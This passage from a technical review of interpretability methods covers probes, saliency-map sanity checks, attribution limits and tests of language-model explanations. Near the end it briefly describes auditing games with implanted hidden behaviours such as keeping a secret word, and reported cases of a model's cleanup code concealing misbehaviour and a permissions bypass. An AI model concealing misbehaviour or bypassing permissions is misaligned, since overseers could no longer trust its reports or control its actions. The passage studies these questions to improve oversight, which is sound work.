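Even information that clearly goes beyond a prompt's wording may not affect the model's output. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the *realization effect*, the finding that people take more risk after a loss still on paper than after one they have settled. They computed the average difference between Gemma 3 4B's layer 18 activations on paired prompts with open and settled outcomes. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some that another model had written.

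Walsh and Barkett then steered along the direction while the model decided how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the steering strength. Steering the opposite way also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was zero in every case. They conclude that finding a readable representation does not show that a model relies on it.

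That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show why steering failed. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, strong steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent. Steering along this direction may have been a poor way to change whatever the model uses to answer. The model's answers also had not reproduced the realization effect seen in humans, so there was no such effect for the representation to explain.

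Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, report a similar null result. After they balanced topics and prompt lengths, their probe predicted with about 74 per cent accuracy whether a model would solve a problem. Steering the model along the probe's direction did not change its solutions. They describe what the probe detects as a belief that the problem is solvable, but their labels recorded whether the model solved it, so the probe may have detected difficulty instead. Even if the probe did detect a belief, changing that belief need not change the solution, just as becoming more confident does not make someone better at arithmetic. A fairer test would measure whether steering changes behaviour that should depend on confidence, such as whether the model expresses doubt.

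### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have worked for years on probes that detect whether a model treats a statement as true. *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does so without any labels. For each statement, the researcher records one state with "Yes" appended and one with "No", and trains a probe that gives them scores p₊ and p₋ between 0 and 1. The training minimises

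(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would have a loss of zero, so Burns and colleagues normalised the "Yes" and "No" states separately. Even with this change, a probe would have a loss of zero if it scored 1 for short statements with "Yes" and long statements with "No", and 0 for the rest. A low loss therefore does not show that the probe detects truth.

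Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a check on opposite statements. They pair a safe claim with a harmful one and get four scores, S₊ and S₋ for the safe claim with "Yes" and "No", and H₊ and H₋ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

CI = S₊H₊ + S₋H₋,

which is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Their polar consistency measure is

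PC = ½[(S₊ − H₋)² + (S₋ − H₊)²] · sign(S₊ − H₊) · sign(H₋ − S₋).

PC is close to zero when accepting one claim goes with rejecting the other, and negative when the preference depends on whether the prompt ends in "Yes" or "No". Scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, in the order above, give a CI of 0.17 and a PC of 0.001. Scores of 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46 give a CI of 0.74 and a PC of −0.21. Both measures concern only coherence, so a model that consistently favoured the harmful claim could score as well as one that favoured the safe claim.

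As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In larger models, this changed the average PC by 0.274 and the average CI by 0.322, whereas switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by 0.030 and 0.073. Since "not" was about equally common in safe and harmful statements, the probes could not have separated them by that word alone. However, the comparison excludes layers where the probe separated the claims poorly, so it covers only the models' most orderly representations.

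Whether one truth direction works for both plain and negated statements depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. On negated statements, they were almost always wrong between layers 4 and 10, with an AUROC near 0, but became accurate in the middle layers. The early direction apparently tracks an association between city and country, which the model combines with the negation in later layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes decodable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes generalise poorly to statements that need several steps to check.

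Evidence on other kinds of rewording is mixed. A model's internal state may change little across wordings but still enough to make a particular probe fail. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, in all five model designs tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a loss of only 7.2 per cent for a correctness probe, but its paraphrases only added phrases such as "Simply put" before the answers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating statements left probe performance unchanged but worsened a measure based on the model's own outputs, so a probe can also be less sensitive to rewording than an output-based measure.

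*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an explanation that could reconcile such results: models contain many truth directions, some that work across most subjects and others limited to one. In its experiments, the narrow directions steered outputs more effectively than the general ones. The probe that generalises best may therefore not be the closest to what a model uses for a given answer.

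### Stories that contradict themselves

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, looked for a gap between representation and answer in reading. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychology experiments. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. One version has described her as a strict vegetarian of ten years, and the other as someone who never worries about her diet. The critical sentence is the same in both.

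The researchers trained probes on the state at the end of that sentence and on the state at the end of the story. They also measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability, and asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7. The table shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, at separating coherent from incoherent versions.

| Model | Probe at the sentence | Probe at the end | Perplexity of the sentence | Coherence rating |
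|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 73.7 |

The ratings differed little between coherent and incoherent stories. Qwen2.5 7B gave coherent stories an average rating of 6.63 and incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B showed the largest difference, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. The last two models in the table generate reasoning before they answer, but this did not close the gap. They sometimes flagged harmless details as contradictions.

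The information may fade before the model has to give its rating, as suggested by the fact that probes perform worse at the end of the story. It may also remain at the critical sentence, where later positions can still access it, but the model fails to retrieve it when giving the rating. Patching states between the two versions of a story could help distinguish these explanations.

A further test raises doubts about what the probes detected. de Langis and colleagues used versions of the stories in which a later passage removes the contradiction, for example by explaining that an acquaintance had confused Mary with someone else. The cheeseburger is then still surprising but no longer incoherent. Probes separated these stories from the incoherent ones with 64 per cent accuracy in Llama 3.1 70B, 62 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B, and between 41 and 58 per cent in the smaller models. These scores come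 from the best layer in each model, so they overstate how well the probes performed. The original probes may therefore have detected an unexpected event. If a model represents the surprise but not the contradiction, it has no representation of incoherence that its rating could fail to reflect.

Perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to words, did about as well as the probes in several models. Those probabilities are part of the model's output, so a tester who can see them could have found much of the same signal without access to the activations, but would have needed to know which sentence to check.

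## Saliency maps that barely change when the network's weights are randomised

Probes and word probabilities can reveal information missing from a model's answers, while post-hoc explanations are meant to account for those answers. For image classifiers, the most familiar kind is a *saliency map*, a picture that marks the pixels that mattered to the classification. In 2018 researchers found that some popular saliency methods produce almost the same map for a trained network as for a copy with random weights, which cannot recognise anything.

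### Marking the pixels that mattered

An image classifier computes a score S for each class and answers with the highest-scoring one. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the winning score,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which shows how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, and its score for "cat" is S = 3x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The gradient is (3, 1), so the first pixel matters more. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives (0.6, 0.9), so the second pixel matters more. Both maps are correct, because the gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel's brightness changed, and the product measures each pixel's contribution to the current score of 1.5.

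Other methods modify the gradient. *SmoothGrad* averages it over many noisy copies of the image. *Integrated Gradients* averages it along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it works back through the network's ReLU units, which produces cleaner pictures. *Grad-CAM* uses the gradient at a late layer to make a coarse map of important regions.

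LIME and SHAP also work on tables and text. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. A feature's value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all combinations of the other features. These values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference data. In their standard forms, both methods need only inputs and outputs, so they summarise a model's behaviour without measuring its internal state.

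### Two tests with random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network must depend on them. To test whether saliency maps do, they replaced the learned weights with random ones in steps, from the output towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. They used 17 steps for Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

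The label test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 per cent of those labels right. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation also still highlighted most of a digit when the network had learned shuffled labels.

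In maps made with Integrated Gradients and with the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also remained similar, but when the researchers included the signs of the values in the ranking, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

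The two-pixel image shows how this can happen. If random weights of −1 and −2 replace 3 and 1, the gradient changes from (3, 1) to (−1, −2), making the second pixel the more important one. The product changes from (0.6, 0.9) to (−0.2, −1.8). Both signs reverse, but a picture that shows only sizes still marks the second pixel more strongly because that pixel is brighter. A black pixel has a product of zero with any weights, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape.

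Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and found that they looked very similar. They explained the similarity using a one-layer network that applies the same 3 by 3 filter across the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern is uniform in plain areas but changes at edges. The map therefore outlines objects even when the filter is random, and a person who expects the network to use the bird in a photo will find that outline convincing.

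### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can determine the result. If a picture contains only a digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. The similarity then comes from the task and is not evidence against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network's map ought to differ from a randomised network's. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves of the joined picture for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method can respond to what a network has learned.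 But for ordinary photographs with one central object, a user still cannot tell its map of a trained network from its map of a random one. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the randomisation test, done properly, may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test ranks methods differently from another common test. They blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how much the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient on this blurring test, as did several versions of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.

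They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the weight test favours noisy methods. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and two maps of pure noise are very dissimilar. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which raises their scores.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on that patch, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong when the weights above them are random. By Binder and colleagues' formula, a group of units then has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching the contribution of an equally large group that is ten times as active. In networks with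 connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may hardly change the output, and then a faithful map should hardly change either.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

### Random networks as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

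Researchers still use the weight test, though unevenly and with more caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, describes both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reviewed explanations of models that combine kinds of input, such as images and text, and found no study that had used a randomisation test.

Recent results show that the outcome of this test depends heavily on the network and the measure. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input both do well in a weather model, although they gave mixed results on photographs in 2018. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared its own maps before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their rank correlation was −0.163. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps. For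 example, the two-pixel maps (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, though they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, found that SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after only the final classifier was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. But the layers below the classifier were intact, so Binder and colleagues would expect some similarity. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were similar, at 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. The evidence against SplitLRP, a variant of LRP in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), is stronger. Its rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 after the researchers randomised a classifier's last three layers, so its maps barely depend on what those layers learned.

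*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a revised test that measures how much more complex the saliency map becomes when the network is fully randomised, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

Researchers have also used random networks to test methods other than saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. In the paper's example, a simple probe on the activations of an untrained language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. This is presumably because a random network preserves some information about the words in its input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*,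 tested sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features. Features from random transformers often received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on random networks and reporting a finding only if the trained network's result stands out from theirs. The probability of beating 20 random copies by chance is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The paper calls this test a low bar because passing it does not settle which of several incompatible explanations is right, as with the tiny XOR networks.

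### When several methods agree

A user who distrusts one explanation might compare it with one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

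Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between six methods in several ways. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

These agreement scores need to be compared with chance. For records of criminal defendants with seven features, the comparison used each method's top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. Stricter measures, which also require features to have the same rank, showed much more disagreement. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10 per cent of the time.

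On photographs, the importance rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, while those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. The higher correlation does not make LIME and SHAP more trustworthy, because both methods altered the same segments of each photograph, whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Relatedly, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods built on the same axioms tend to produce similar results. Agreement between two such methods adds little evidence that either is right, since they may share the same errors.

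When the methods disagreed, the data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey, they either relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

A harder test of an explanation is whether it reveals something the user does not already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to images and trained models to rely on them. They tested saliency-type methods, methods that look for human concepts and methods that rank training examples by influence. None of these was effective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency-type methods also gave false positives for models that did not use the artefact. *Explainer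 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some methods. It tests whether explanations of models that rely on an artefact differ from explanations of models that do not. This comparison is useful to a researcher who has both kinds of model, but someone with a single model cannot make it.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some disappointments of this kind are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

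- *Completeness*: the features' values add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value is the same as if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions with any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood and straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this condition.

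Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and decides by some rule that looks only at the explanation. Let *sensitivity* and *specificity* be the rule's worst-case chances of a correct verdict on models of each kind. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A single pixel shows why. Suppose its brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness then fixes the pixel's attribution at S(0.5) − S(0), where S is the network's score. Suppose also that two networks both score 0 for black and 1 at brightness 0.5, but the first network's score rises steadily through that point, while the second's peaks at 0.3 and is falling by 0.5. The pixel's attribution is 1 in both cases, although brightening it slightly would raise the first score and lower the second.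 The attribution depends on the score at the distant baseline, but the question is how the score responds to small changes around the current brightness. The plain gradient is positive for the first network and negative for the second, so it gives the correct direction for small enough changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how networks trained on real data behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and measured how the outputs responded to changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these responses about as well as guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

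Their remedy is a behavioural test: change the feature repeatedly and see what the output does. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. To detect a change of size ε when the feature varies by up to δ, n random trials succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect a sensitive model 92 per cent of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features at once. Even so, querying the model is a more reliable way to find out what it would output than interpreting a SHAP value.

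*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. Equally accurate models may rely on either one. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete. Disagreement between explanations can therefore reflect a real difference between models with the same outputs.

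### Stable outputs, explanations and internal states

Robustness researchers often test whether something stays the same when the input changes. The result depends on whether they look at the output, the explanation or the internal state. The table gives three tiny networks with two hidden units each. The hidden units hold 3x₁ and x₂ in the first and last networks, and x₁ and x₂ in the middle one. The explanation is the gradient of the score.

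| Network and change of input | Output | Explanation | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score is 3x₁ + x₂; input goes from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.3) | Stable: 1.5 both times | Stable: (3, 1) both times | Moves from (0.6, 0.9) to (1.2, 0.3) |
| Score is the larger of x₁ and x₂; input goes from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) | Stable: 0.51 both times | Flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Nearly stable: each unit moves by 0.01 |
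| Answer is "cat" if 3x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5; input goes from (0.20, 0.89) to (0.20, 0.91) | Flips from "not cat" to "cat" | Stable: (3, 1) both times | Nearly stable: one unit moves by 0.02 |

In each row, two of the three are stable and the third is not, so stability in any two does not guarantee stability in the third. Instability is not always a fault. In the second row, the explanation should flip because the pixel that determines the score has changed.

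### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

An internal state can also be too stable. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for very different inputs that produce the same activations. They call these *model metamers*, after metamers, which are physically different colours that look identical to people. In the first row of the table, the two inputs are metamers at the output but not at the hidden layer.

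To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image. They then took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. Every later layer then matched too, including the output. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random images match each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the original.

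People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original images. Their accuracy was close to chance on metamers from the last layers of all ten standard vision networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. The problem remained in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely more on shape than on texture.

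Testing these networks only on photographs would not have revealed this failure. Making a metamer required access to the activations, but once one exists, the error is visible in the network's behaviour, because it classifies a patch of noise as a dog.

Metamers show that a network ignores differences that matter to people, on inputs far out of distribution. They do not show that its representations are incoherent. The differences a network ignores are largely specific to that network. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised too. So two networks can agree on ordinary photographs and disagree completely about an image that one of them cannot distinguish from a photograph.

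Passing the metamer test would prove little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be exact copies of the original input.

### Training for stability

*Adversarial training* aims at stable outputs. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a training image that does most damage, and then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The training minimises the average of

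max L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the error, f the network, y the correct label and ε the largest change allowed. The search makes every step more expensive, and the resulting networks usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

Adversarial training also changed the networks' internal states. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, people recognised a vision network's metamers significantly more often when it had been trained adversarially, but not when it had been trained with random changes of the same size. Metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

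More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks, modified in different ways, resisted adversarial changes equally well, yet people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. A robustness score therefore cannot replace a test of the internal state. Adversarial training also does not guarantee robustness to changes that are larger than the ε used in training or of a different kind.

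Researchers can also train models to have well-behaved explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. Other objectives could penalise explanations that change when the input changes slightly. Either penalty competes with accuracy. If the explanation is a gradient, training also takes more computation, because it has to work out how that gradient depends on the weights.

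Such training gives users more consistent explanations but makes that consistency weaker evidence. If a developer has trained a model until LIME and SHAP agree, their agreement mainly shows that the training worked. Stability can also make explanations less useful. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that explanations which vary smoothly with the input can give wrong advice near where the best change to the input suddenly switches. In the table's second network, the best pixel to brighten switches from the first to the second when their values cross, so a map that changed gradually would be misleading for some images.

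Neither kind of explanation training tests whether the explanation is faithful. A developer could rerun the weight-randomisation test on the finished model to check that its saliency maps still depend on what it learned, and could alter the pixels the maps highlight to see whether the output changes. The developer would have to intervene on the activations or weights to find out whether the internal representation had also become more orderly.

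## Explanations of language-model behaviour tested by changing the prompt

A saliency map only marks parts of an input, but a language model can describe in words how it reached an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared one such description with a trace of the model's computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method schools teach, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one.

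### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In the trace, the model works along two paths at once. One path uses a rough rule that puts the sum near 92. The other looks up only the last digits in a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes improve its predictions.

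The tracing method studies the model indirectly. The researchers train a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network and follow how its components influence one another, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. It reproduces the original activations imperfectly and copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes.

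The researchers therefore treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. An unexpected case gives good support for the last-digit path. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal's volume 36, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model does not also carry the 1 is weaker, because a carrying mechanism could be in a part of the network that the replacement model misses.

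Wrong answers would not easily settle the question either. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so does someone who estimates the sum at 88 and looks for the nearest number ending in 5.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Few answers come with a trace of the model's computation, so researchers need another way to check its explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses *counterfactual simulatability*, the criterion that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. This criterion tests an explanation against the model's behaviour, so an explanation can pass without matching the computation. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would predict its answers to most sums.

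The researchers' main example is a coding mistake by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user's program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 responses, which suggests that the names max and min had misled it.

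Karvonen and colleagues built a program called CHIVE to find and investigate such behaviour automatically. It has four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from the model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour in the responses and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Let an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
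4. Have a judge model score how well these experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weak cases.

The experiments ruled out several other explanations for the randomNum mistake. It was just as common when the function appeared without the surrounding program, and it still occurred 73 per cent of the time when a comment explained what the parameters did. Renaming only max cut the error rate to 17 per cent, and renaming only min cut it to 7 per cent, so the effect depends on the pair of names.

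A language model writes CHIVE's explanations, and the researchers treat only the measured results as ground truth. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit the agent had chosen to test.

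### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether access to a model's internal state helps to predict these results. A predictor model received the conversation and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
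- A *natural-language autoencoder* produces a free-form description in words of a given activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features present in a given activation, each with a short label.

The predictor could not use steering or activation patching, because changing the model's internal state would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The table gives AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

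| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers also found no benefit with a second target model, with more tool calls, or on 4,433 claims not filtered for quality. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success.

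The main reason seems to be that the tools' outputs rarely identify the feature changed by the edit as a cause of the behaviour. They usually mention both, but the conversation already shows both. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit mattered, and the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of these claims, compared with 30 per cent of claims in which the edit made little difference, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

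The predictor tended to answer that an edit would have no effect when no link was visible. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not.

In one case, a reasonable description misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor treated the default as irrelevant.

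The tool helped in another case, where Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The descriptions repeated that phrase and didn't mention decompiled code. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding context.

### Where the tools have helped

Similar tools have clearly helped in *auditing games*, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator has to discover it. For example, one model had learned to keep a word secret, and a successful strategy was to look for concepts that were active just before its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. An implanted behaviour often leaves this kind of anomaly. When Gemma misreads randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing stands out. Success in an auditing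 game may therefore not carry over to behaviour that arises without such training.

CHIVE's test also differs from how developers use interpretability tools. Most of the behaviours it finds are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Anyone who can sample from the model can also learn what a prompt edit does by trying it, but the tools are most valuable when no such check exists.

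Developers often want to know what a model represented internally, not what caused its action. Karvonen and colleagues, in their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, give an example from the company's own reports, the claim that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". A tool could correctly detect a representation of concealment without helping to predict the effect of an edit to the prompt.

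According to the summary, however, such claims usually matter because of what they imply about causes. Finding that a model registered a permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have carried out the bypass otherwise. Researchers also often take the reading after the action, when a representation of past deception may look much like an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also want developers to separate what a tool revealed from what was already visible in the conversation.

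Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses researchers can test. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The comparison slightly favours the older models, because people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions. But a list of possible causes still seems easy to get, and choosing between them is harder.

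### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

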